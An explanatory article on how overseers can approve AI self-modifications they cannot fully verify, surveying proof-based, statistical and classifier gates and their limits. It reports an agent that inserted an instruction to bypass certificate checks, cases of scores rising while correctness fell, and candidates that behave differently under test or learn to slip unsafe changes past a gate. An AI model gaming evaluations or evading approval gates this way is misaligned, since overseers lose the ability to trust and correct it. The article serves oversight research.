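# Decision rules for approving an AI system's self-modifications that its overseers cannot fully verify

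## What is being approved, and what overseers cannot check

Some AI systems can propose lasting changes to themselves. A coding agent may rewrite the instructions it loads at the start of each job, add a tool, or produce training data for its next version. If someone must approve the change before it takes effect, their decision resembles an engineer's approval of a new brake part. However, the change usually affects more than anyone can measure. Tests may show that the new version fixes more bugs without showing whether it also exposes a password once in ten thousand jobs. Can predicted benefit justify approval when some effects can't be measured, and if so, how much benefit is enough?

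The *overseer* is the person, team or automated evaluator responsible for approving or refusing a change. The *incumbent* is the version now in use, and the *candidate* is its proposed replacement. The *gate* is the procedure for approving, rejecting or referring a candidate based on evidence about it. A *checked dimension* is an effect that the overseer can measure reliably enough to act on, and an *unchecked dimension* is an effect that matters but that the overseer cannot measure reliably before deciding. *Predicted benefit* is the improvement that the overseer expects from the candidate, based on tests or forecasts.

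### What counts as a self-modification

A *self-modification* is a lasting change, proposed or produced by an AI system, to its own weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's responses), instructions, tools, memory or training procedure. An agent's correction to its own draft does not count as lasting. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, note that a corrected output disappears when the episode ends. Changes to the harness (the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn a model into an agent) accumulate indefinitely.

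Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, argues that whether a system has modified itself depends on where one draws its boundary. A change that an outside training program makes to a model is not self-modification if the system is only the model, but it can be if the system also includes the training program. For approval, the wider boundary is usually more useful because the overseer is responsible for everything that is deployed.

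Targets differ in reach, meaning how much later behaviour, and how many later changes, a single modification affects. In roughly rising order:

1. Instructions affect the jobs that load them, and a reviewer can read them.
2. Tools add actions. An agent with a new database client can delete a table that it could previously only describe.
3. Memory can steer any later job that retrieves it, and it keeps growing after the approval.
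4. Weights affect every response, including responses on tasks that nobody had in mind. Even harmless-looking further training can weaken a model's safety behaviour, according to work that Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) review in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*.
5. The training procedure shapes the weights of all later versions.
6. The evaluator is the test suite, grading model or other mechanism that defines "better". Changing it alters what will pass for an improvement from then on.

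Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also revises the criteria or mechanisms of improvement, with no fixed external standard. Koch likewise separates changes to local rules, changes to the rules and mechanisms that control those rules, and changes to the evaluation criterion.

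The order is only rough, because changing even a line of text, the lowest target on the list, can have wide and lasting effects. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both its own procedure for making improvements and a second agent that performs tasks. Some poisoned benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, and in response the editing agent added a standing instruction to bypass certificate checks on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks outside the benchmark, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

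### Why the decision is already practical

AI developers now use their models to build the next ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code it merges, and that a typical engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Tom's Hardware, reporting the claims, notes that they are self-reported and unaudited. Anthropic's own essay on the subject, *When AI builds itself*, concedes that an eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its August 2026 risk report, as Benzinga (2026) summarises it, the company judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. It held that view with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate: they no longer registered increases in ability. OpenAI has set a target more than it has given a measurement.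 It aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has taken the closest outside look so far. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, and the blogger thezvi quotes its conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence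 interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. It roughly guesses that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the newest internal model estimated their own speed-up at as much as twelvefold, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

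There are good reasons to treat the doubling as uncertain. METR points out that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth in the baseline years may have been unusually slow. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which is a news site's summary and so a weaker source than the others. Outsiders cannot rework the calculation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster.

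Another objection concerns what the doubling means. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity asks who specifies the "well-specified tasks", and suspects that human researchers mostly do. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of it, but almost none of strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor alone. He adds that METR ruled out only training compute, while labs have also enormously expanded the compute they use to run finished models. That last point seems to bear more on how much compute the acceleration requires than on whether it is happening, since AI help with research consists of running models. thezvi is far more pessimistic about the same findings, and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

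Even weak recursion, in which people still set the tasks and sign off the results, creates an approval problem. Those people are the overseers, and they receive more machine-written changes each month. They may also disagree about what they are reviewing. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

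### The decision and its two errors

Pu and colleagues divide a round of self-improvement into four stages: diagnosing a limitation, generating a revision, evaluating it, and putting it into effect. The approval gate comes between the last two. There, the overseer considers the proposed revision, the evidence about it, and their prior beliefs, such as how often the same agent's earlier changes turned out badly. The overseer then approves the revision, rejects it, or refers it to a human with more time or knowledge. In most of the systems that Chen and colleagues survey, an automatic signal scores each change while people audit outcomes and control deployment, so the overseer is often a combination of software and people.

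Let D be the value of the candidate minus the value of the incumbent, by whatever standard the overseer uses. A *false approval* is approving a candidate when D is below zero, that is, when it is in fact worse. A false rejection is refusing one when D is above zero. If the overseer can express every effect in the same units, D splits into two parts:

D = b + u

where b is the change on the checked dimensions and u the change on the unchecked ones. Tests narrow down b. For u the overseer has little beyond prior beliefs, and a candidate with a real gain of b is still a false approval if u is a loss larger than b. Even b needs some care: Pu and colleagues cite work in which the scores used for acceptance rose while correctness by an outside measure fell.

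Overseers can choose whether to add b and u. Under a *compensatory rule*, enough benefit on one dimension can offset a loss or risk on another. Under a *veto rule*, failure on one dimension blocks approval regardless of the benefit elsewhere. A hospital applies a compensatory rule when it accepts a slower scanner because its images are sharper, and a veto rule when it refuses any scanner that exceeds a radiation limit.

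A stricter gate on the same evidence makes fewer false approvals and more false rejections. False rejections are harder to notice, because a good candidate that never ran leaves no record of the benefits it would have brought, while a bad candidate in use may eventually cause damage that somebody traces back to it. Referral also takes up reviewers' time and keeps an inferior incumbent in use for longer.

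Because a self-modifying system makes many proposals, an overseer may also set an *error budget*, the total probability or rate of false approvals it will allow over a series of changes. *Rollback* means restoring the incumbent after a candidate has gone into use. It can cut short the harm from a false approval if someone notices the harm.

### An illustrative case: the compressed memory

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an agent to repair software. Between jobs, the agent keeps plain-text notes on which tests fail at random, which fixes worked and which parts of the code are fragile. The agent proposes replacing these notes with a compressed memory, a block of numbers that the agent can use but reviewers cannot read.

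On the company's test set, the share of successful repairs rises from 62% to 70%, a gain worth 8 units of money a quarter. The new memory might also carry a hidden fault, such as a stored lesson that a repair passes sooner if the agent switches off a security check. Such a fault would cost 200 units a quarter. The reviewers put its probability between 1% and 10%, with a best guess of 3%.

Reviewers can check whether tests pass, but not what the compressed memory holds or how it steers repairs. Koch distinguishes an observer's ability to inspect a system from the ability to modify it. Under this proposal, reviewers would lose the ability to inspect individual entries but could still erase the compressed memory or restore the old notes. They could no longer find and delete one bad entry, or see that there was any reason to.

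At the best guess of 3%, the expected loss from a fault is 0.03 × 200 = 6 units a quarter, a little less than the gain. At 10%, it is 20 units, well over twice the gain. Whether the gain exceeds the expected loss therefore depends on a probability that the reviewers cannot estimate more precisely, and what they could do about that depends on why they cannot.

### Four reasons a dimension goes unchecked

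Sometimes a check exists but costs too much. The company could have senior engineers read every line the agent writes for a quarter, and they would find most faults of the security-check kind. But if the reading costs 30 units, it uses up almost a year of the benefit. A dimension left unchecked because of cost may become checkable once someone finds a cheaper method.

Tests can also miss a fault because it is rare. Suppose the fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each repair, independently of the others. The chance that it never appears in a test of 500 repairs is (1 − 1/10,000)^500, or about 95%. Since a faulty candidate would usually pass, a clean result should barely change the reviewers' estimate of whether the candidate has the fault. Longer tests help, but the length needed grows as the fault gets rarer.

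The evaluator may instead lack the competence to recognise a visible failure. The reviewers can print out the compressed memory in full and learn nothing from it. More time would not help them, but a new method of reading the memory might. Automated evaluators have the same weakness to differing degrees. Chen and colleagues rank them from formal verifiers, which guarantee soundness, down to a model's unaided assessment of its own work. They observe that self-improvement has gone furthest where the signal is strongest: training on self-generated data works in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, and degrades elsewhere.

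The last reason is that the candidate behaves differently in tests than in use. This can happen without anything like intent, since the test repositories may be so small and new that the memory never fills enough for compression to lose information. A capable model may also respond to cues that it is being tested. In either case, the test results no longer represent what happens in use, and more tests of the same sort only make the overseer surer of how the candidate behaves in tests. This also makes the result on the checked dimension less reliable, because the 70% success rate came from the same tests.

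Overseers can easily choose the wrong remedy. Running ten times as many test repairs would help if the fault is rare, but not if the graders cannot tell a bad repair from a good one or the fault appears only outside the test environment. The compressed-memory case probably involves several of these obstacles at once, because nobody can read the memory, the fault may be rare, and a few weeks of testing will not fill the memory as a year of use would. A larger budget would reduce some of these obstacles, but computability theory rules out any general procedure for checking certain properties of programs, whatever the budget.

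## Limits on proof, classification and testing

The strictest rule would require a proof that a self-modification is an improvement before it is approved. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program based on this principle. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful.

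The machine starts from a set of axioms. They describe its hardware, its initial code, the rewards and costs of its actions, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula for success. A search routine then produces pairs, each consisting of a rewrite and an attempted proof, until one of the proofs ends in this statement:

expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of continuing with the present code

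A machine that keeps its present code also keeps searching, so the right-hand side already counts any better rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber also allows a weaker condition, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine switches as soon as it proves that the change does not make things worse. Either proof would cover all of D, both the checked part b and the unchecked part u, as long as the designers had written both parts into the utility function.

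Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Other statements have proofs that are too long for a real machine to find. Schmidhuber replies that a proof only has to show which of two options is better, not how good either is. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a search subroutine saves more time than making the change takes.

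Learned systems rarely offer such easy cases. An engineer can write down a neural network's weights and arithmetic exactly, but nobody has axioms for the users, websites and code repositories that the network will meet, or a formula for a good repair. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new testing tool. The tool looks beneficial, but it may confuse the agent if it was tuned for a different setup. The paper's system replaces the proof with a benchmark. The agent edits its own code, and each new version attempts a set of programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, success on SWE-bench, a collection of real software-repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. This is good evidence about b, but it does not change u.

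*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent whose mathematical proofs must pass Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. When the agent rewrites its own workflow, however, the new code gets only basic execution and smoke tests, which are quick checks that it runs at all, rather than a proof that it is correct.

### Gates that must always answer

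Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can judge every change correctly for programs in general, even if it doesn't require a proof for each change. They treat the incumbent p and the candidate q as programs, each with a true score that depends on what the program does when it runs. The gate must always finish and answer "approve" or "reject". It is *sound* if it approves only real improvements, and *complete* if it approves every real improvement.

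For the proof, they choose a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Let the incumbent output 0, so that it scores 0, and let the candidate work as follows:

1. Run the gate on the pair (p, q), where q is the candidate's own code.
2. If the gate approves, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

Suppose a candidate q runs the gate on its own code, then scores 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate approves q, it has accepted a change that is no improvement, and if it rejects q, it has turned away a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way, so every gate misjudges at least one candidate.

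Moser and colleagues rule out several apparent ways around the theorem. A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time is also impossible, because a deterministic program could run through every sequence of coin flips and return the more likely answer. Keeping the gate's code secret stops a proposer from directly building the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict the next one. Asking the gate only to pick one improvement from a list does not help either, because the program that writes the list can use the same construction. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a human, but this is not evidence that humans do better.

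Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result for gates is close to Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute. It is also a worst-case result and gives no estimate of how often a real candidate would behave like q. But a candidate can come close to behaving like q without the recursion theorem, because if it can tell that it is running in production, it can infer that the gate approved it.

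A gate can be sound, meaning it never approves a bad change, if it is allowed to reject some good ones. A gate that rejects everything is sound but useless. Where proofs are available, a better design approves a change only when it comes with a proof that a fixed, reliable checker accepts, as in the Gödel machine. Such a gate still misses infinitely many real improvements, because confirming that q beats p requires confirming that p scores 0, and if p runs forever, no finite period of observation can confirm that in general.

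The gate also regains completeness if the overseer accepts a limited score. If a program must answer within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of candidates with a time limit on producing each, the gate can run them all and will find an improvement in the limited score whenever the list contains one. The self-referring candidate fails here because it runs the gate inside itself. The gate takes more than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

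The limited score may be the wrong one, though. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which it rises every round while the true score falls. With ten tasks, the chain goes like this:

| Round | Correct within the time limit (limited score) | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Correct in all (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
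| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and breaks another. The gate approves all five updates, correctly by its own score, and the system ends up half as good as it was. None of the updates involves self-reference or deception. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally re-testing with a longer time limit, which would expose the lost answers. This works only because the time limit is what hides the loss in their example.

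In another preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues more broadly that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system will remain safe after its next self-modification. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep a safety certificate. The undecidability result applies Rice's theorem to the property of preserving safety. It holds under its stated assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification throws away every answer but one. An overseer can decide that case at once, because the modified program is never safe.

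### Sorting changes into safe and unsafe

Many practical gates reduce each change to a few features or a risk score and approve it if the result looks good enough, without proving anything or testing the candidate exhaustively. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint from March 2026, Scrivens asks how well such a classifier can perform over a long series of changes. The core inequality is standard, as Scrivens says, and the new part is applying it to repeated self-modification.

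Suppose that the scores of unsafe changes follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on 0, and those of safe changes an identical curve centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The separation between the classes is then 1. The gate approves any change that scores above a threshold t. Write Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The gate then approves a share δ = 1 − Φ(t) of the unsafe changes and a share s = 1 − Φ(t − 1) of the safe ones. Eliminating t gives

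s = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + 1)

To hold δ to 1%, the overseer must set t at about 2.33. That is 1.33 standard deviations above the average safe change, so only about 9% of safe changes pass. At a δ of 0.1%, fewer than 2% pass. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other rule using the same score can pass more safe changes at the same δ.

The argument extends beyond bell curves. Let L(x) be how many times likelier a feature value x is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. The share of safe changes that pass equals the average of L over the unsafe changes, counting only the values that the gate approves. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, then gives, for any α > 1,

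s ≤ C × δ^β, where β = 1 − 1/α and C = (average of L^α over unsafe changes)^(1/α)

provided that the average in C is finite. Now consider an endless series of changes. Scrivens wants the sum of the false-approval rates δ₁ + δ₂ + … to stay finite, so that risk is bounded, and the sum of the pass rates s₁ + s₂ + … to grow without limit, so that improvement never stops. If δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ with p above 1, and an α exists that makes pβ greater than 1 while keeping C finite, the second sum is finite as well. The gate will then almost surely stop approving safe changes at some point. Scrivens grants that this argument fails for risk schedules that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n).

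For a finite series, the best policy is to spread the risk budget evenly, because each extra unit of tolerated risk yields fewer good approvals than the one before. With a million changes and a budget of 1, δ is one in a million at every step and s is about 0.000087, which gives about 87 approvals in total. Scrivens contrasts this with roughly 500,000 approvals for a verifier that approves any change within a proven safe distance of a known safe version.

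Those totals are sums of rates, not counts of approvals. The classifier would approve 87 safe changes only if all million proposals were safe, and the budget would equal one expected false approval only if all million were unsafe. With an even mixture, the expected result is about 44 approvals of safe changes and 0.5 false approvals. The verifier's 500,000 assumes that it passes half of all safe changes, but in Scrivens's trials it passed 35% on GPT-2, a small language model, and 29% on a simulated robot controller. The gap between the classifier and the verifier remains large after these corrections.

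The choice of separation matters far more. At a separation of 2 the same formula allows about 2,950 approvals, and at 3 about 40,000. A companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026), measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 on three simulated robots, which would allow one or two approvals in a million. But the changes it tested were random noise added to a controller's weights. A coding agent edits its instructions or tools for a purpose, and nobody has measured how far apart its good and bad edits are.

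The companion paper also reports that all eighteen classifiers tested on a small controller failed, including networks that fitted their training data perfectly. These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the classifiers ran with a fixed false-approval rate, and any fixed rate above zero adds up to unlimited risk over an endless series of modifications, however good the classifier is.

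The bound also assumes that the classes overlap, so that an unsafe change could have any features a safe change has. This is plausible for a crude score, since two compressed memories can easily receive the same score. It cannot hold everywhere for the full set of weights, because the verifier works only if some region around the known safe version contains no unsafe changes. A classifier that used distance from that version as a feature could copy the verifier exactly. The contrast is therefore mainly between gates with poor information and gates with good information, and much less between classification and verification. Scrivens partly accepts this, listing updates restricted to a region verified in advance among the cases the theorem does not cover.

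Stationarity, the assumption that the distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay the same throughout, is harder to defend for a self-improving agent. The agent's proposals change as it does, and it may learn which unsafe changes pass the gate. Scrivens offers an extension to changing distributions, but he states the condition as p > α when his own inequality requires p > α/(α − 1). He also says the finite ceiling doesn't depend on stationarity, but the formula behind the figure of 87 uses one fixed separation between the distributions for all million steps. The ceiling would rise if the distributions drifted apart and fall if the agent learned to make unsafe changes resemble safe ones.

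### Testing for rare failures

An overseer can also just run the candidate many times and count failures. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

An overseer who sees 500 repairs without a failure can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 0.6%. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, the overseer needs 30,000 repairs without a failure.

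In the compressed-memory case, the estimated chance of a hidden fault starts at 3%. If the fault appears in one repair in 10,000, then 30,000 clean repairs would lower that estimate to about 0.15%, which would be enough to approve the candidate. But if the fault appears in one repair in a million, the same number of clean repairs would lower it only to 2.9%.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, studied this problem for software that must fail less than once in ten million to a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate of one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine and 342 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also found that reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs,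 did not remove the need for impossible amounts of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a person who starts with almost no opinion about a program should believe after watching it run. If it has worked for t hours without failing, that person should give it only about an even chance of working for another t hours. Confidence over a much longer period has to come from other evidence, such as the record of similar systems or a proof about part of the design. For a self-modification, the obvious source is the current system's record, but that helps only as far as the overseer has reason to think the modified system behaves like the current one.

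Testing is more practical for a company with a coding agent than for an aircraft maker, because few of the agent's failures kill anyone and the company can run thousands of test repairs in parallel. Independence is then the harder condition to meet. If the 30,000 repairs come from 50 repositories, and the fault depends entirely on the repository, the company has in effect run 50 trials, and the bound is about 6% of repositories.

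Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that a majority vote of N checks errs with probability at most e^(−N/18) if the checks are independent and each is right at least two times in three. About a hundred such checks would bring the error below 0.4%. However, a hundred calls to the same judge model repeat that model's systematic errors, and Lu notes that correlated calls do not meet the independence condition. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to having separately written versions of a program vote, because engineers cannot show that the versions fail independently without doing the testing that the vote was meant to avoid.

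A clean record also applies only to the version that was tested. After each approved change, the count restarts at zero unless the overseer can show that the change doesn't affect the tested behaviour. If an agent proposes one change a day and each change requires 30,000 test repairs, testing would take about 11 million repairs a year.

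## Statistical tests for a long series of changes

Testing can usually show whether a new version fixes more bugs than the old one, though it cannot realistically rule out a one-in-a-million failure. This comparison gets harder when scores are noisy and an agent keeps proposing changes for months. The obvious policy is the greedy rule, which approves any candidate that scores higher than the current version on a test set.

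The greedy rule approves many bad changes by luck. Suppose a candidate is truly 2 points worse than the incumbent, and the two versions get different results on a fifth of all tasks. On 200 test tasks, the candidate will still score higher about a quarter of the time. An agent that proposes many changes will get many bad ones approved this way, and each becomes the starting point for later changes. If the gate reuses its test tasks, the agent can also learn from its past failures on them, so later candidates may score higher on those tasks without being better on others.

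In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) ran the greedy rule for 30 rounds on agents that edit their own prompts, memory and workflows. In one setting, the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, on average about 65% of the approved changes brought no improvement.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. Their aim is to limit the chance of making even one false approval over the whole series. The procedure has six steps:

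1. The agent proposes a change and may screen it on development data.
2. The overseer freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the score and the test, so that nobody can adjust them once results come in.
3. The overseer numbers the test k and reserves part of the error budget for it, written αₖ, before seeing any results.
4. Both versions attempt the same freshly drawn tasks. In the simplest case, a task counts +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the incumbent succeeds, and 0 otherwise.
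5. The gate approves the candidate only if the evidence passes a threshold that depends on αₖ.
6. The overseer records αₖ as spent, even if the candidate failed or someone interrupted the test.

The agent must be unable to edit the evaluator, the test data or the budget record. The tasks must be freshly drawn because the agent may have shaped the candidate around earlier results.

The simplest version of the gate approves the candidate if the average difference over n pairs of results is greater than √(2 ln(1/αₖ)/n). A candidate with no true gain then passes with probability at most αₖ, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that an average is far from its true value.

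The guarantee for the whole series follows in two steps. Let Hₖ be the event that candidate k has no true gain, and Aₖ the event that the gate approves it. Whatever happened in earlier rounds, a candidate with no true gain passes with probability at most αₖ, so the probability that Hₖ and Aₖ both happen is at most αₖ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which is called the union bound. Therefore

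P(at least one false approval) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

where δ is the error budget. The proof does not require the tests to be independent of each other. This matters because each approval changes what the agent proposes next. Wu and colleagues also count a change with no effect as a false approval, which is stricter than counting only changes that make the system worse. If the score stays the same throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ every approved change is a real improvement by that score.

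### What the guarantee costs

An overseer who doesn't know how many changes will come can test the kth change at level αₖ = 0.05/[k(k+1)]. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), everything after the initial 1 cancels when the terms are added, and the infinite series sums to 0.05.

As αₖ shrinks, each test needs more evidence. For a true gain μ and an accepted chance β of missing it, Wu and colleagues show that this many pairs is enough:

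n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

For a true gain of 5 points and 90% power (a 90% chance of detecting the gain), μ is 0.05 and β is 0.1. The formula then gives:

| Test number k | Level αₖ | Pairs of results needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | about 9,500 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | about 14,700 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | about 20,100 |

The number of pairs needed rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of αₖ. The size of the gain matters much more, and detecting a 1-point gain would take 25 times as many pairs. The compressed memory in the earlier example, with its 8-point gain, would need about 3,700 pairs if it came first in the series.

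These numbers are sufficient for one simple test, but a sharper test can need far fewer pairs. For example, if the two versions differ on only a fifth of tasks, a normal approximation gives about 830 pairs for the first test instead of 9,500.

Wu and colleagues also describe a test that can stop early. It works like a series of bets by a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money. Before each task, the gambler stakes a fifth of the money on the candidate, so a win multiplies the money by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8. If the candidate has no true gain, the gambler cannot expect a profit, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate can therefore approve the candidate as soon as the money reaches 1/α, which is 40 units for the first test in the schedule above.

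### How the gate performed

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a small program that approximates integrals. Each proposed change altered how finely the program divided the range of integration, and the score was the share of 36 integrals it computed to within a set tolerance. They simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposals. A greedy rule that used only eight tasks per candidate made at least one false approval in 76.5% of the series, while the Statistical Gödel Machine made none. The Statistical Gödel Machine's average final score was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the greedy rule, but it used about nine times as many pairs.

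However, testing each candidate separately at the 5% level, with no error budget for the whole series, also produced no false approvals. This approach used slightly fewer resources and reached almost exactly the same score. With a stricter tolerance, even the greedy rule made no errors.

A second set of simulations used artificial gains and losses. Separate tests led to a false approval in 3.4% to 4.0% of series, and the shared budget cut this to 0.2% or less. Almost all of the false approvals it prevented were of changes with no effect. The shared budget also rejected more real improvements. In one setting where the largest gains were 10 points, it approved about 0.3 good changes per series, compared with 1.3 for separate tests. This was partly because each test was limited to 512 observations. At the tenth test, no test design could have had more than a 14.6% chance of detecting a 10-point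 gain.

Wu and colleagues also tried the gate on a real image classifier, but for only two attempts. The first candidate beat the incumbent on 3,941 of 25,000 draws and lost on 954, so the gate approved it. The second candidate won on 401 and lost on 405, so the gate rejected it. This shows that the procedure runs, but two attempts are far too few to estimate its error rate over a long series.

The case for a shared budget over separate tests is mainly theoretical, and none of these experiments strongly supports it. If all 40 proposals in a series had no effect, separate tests at 5% could produce at least one false approval with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. A shared budget is therefore most useful when an agent makes many worthless proposals, or when one false approval would be very harmful.

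Over an endless series of changes, a shared budget can also stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, the gate will almost surely approve only finitely many changes. Scrivens reached a similar result for classifiers. Here the overseer may be able to keep improvement going by collecting more evidence for later tests. The hundredth test needs only about twice as many pairs as the first if the gains don't shrink, but in practice they often shrink as the easy improvements run out.

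### Limiting the share of bad approvals

Many developers do not have thousands of fresh tasks for every proposal. Gao and colleagues offer a looser guarantee with a gate called TRUST. It limits the expected share of approvals that are bad, which they call the false evolution rate, rather than the chance of making any bad approval. If the gate approves 50 changes, several of them might be bad.

TRUST also has a looser definition of a bad approval. It uses a *non-inferiority margin*, which is the size of loss at which a change stops being tolerable. With a margin of 10 points, approving a candidate that is truly 4 points worse does not count as an error.

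TRUST's budget rule makes later tests easier to pass if the gate has already approved many changes. Suppose the gate has approved R changes and now tests a candidate at level α. If the candidate is bad and the gate approves it, there will be at least R + 1 approvals by the end, so this mistake adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of bad approvals. The mistake happens with probability at most α, so TRUST counts α/(R + 1) against the budget q. As long as these amounts add up to no more than q, the expected share of bad approvals is no more than q.

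For example, a budget of 0.30 spread evenly over 30 rounds gives 0.01 per round. The first test runs at a level of 0.01, and the level rises to 0.05 after four approvals. Under the schedule of Wu and colleagues, the level would have fallen to 0.00045 by the tenth test.

TRUST also uses a language model to assign more of the budget to candidates that look promising. The guarantee holds even if the model's predictions are poor, because the model sets the level before the test begins and cannot raise the total. In one trial the final score was 44.9% with the model and 43.8% without it. Both figures have standard errors above 1 point, so the difference could easily be noise.

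Gao and colleagues compared several gates on three benchmarks with two language models, running each combination five times for 30 rounds. Across these six settings, the share of approved changes that brought no improvement averaged 45.59% under the greedy rule and 2.78% under TRUST. This measure is stricter than TRUST's guarantee because it counts every change that failed to help. The largest drop from an earlier peak averaged about 5 points under the greedy rule and 0.05 under TRUST. The final gain was only slightly larger under TRUST, at 24.8 points compared with 23.6.

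Of the two gates based on Statistical Gödel Machines, one never approved a change and the other approved three across all its runs. This is unsurprising, because Gao and colleagues had only 200 validation examples per benchmark. With 200 pairs and a level of 0.025, the simple threshold above requires an average gain of 19 points.

PACE, a simpler gate that tests each candidate separately, again did well. On average, about 1% of the changes it approved brought no improvement, a smaller share than TRUST's, and its final gain was 22.4 points. TRUST therefore improves on PACE by approving more good changes, and the experiments do not show that it makes fewer mistakes.

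TRUST's guarantee also depends on an assumption about reused data. The gate returns its validation tasks to the pool after each round, so the agent can tailor later candidates to them. TRUST corrects for this by requiring more evidence from tasks it has used before. The overseer chooses the size of the correction, β, and the proof assumes that reuse never inflates a bad candidate's expected results by more than β allows. In the main experiments β was 0.01, which corresponds to 2 points of score difference. A candidate that is truly 10 points worse could then appear only 8 points worse on reused tasks without breaking the assumption.

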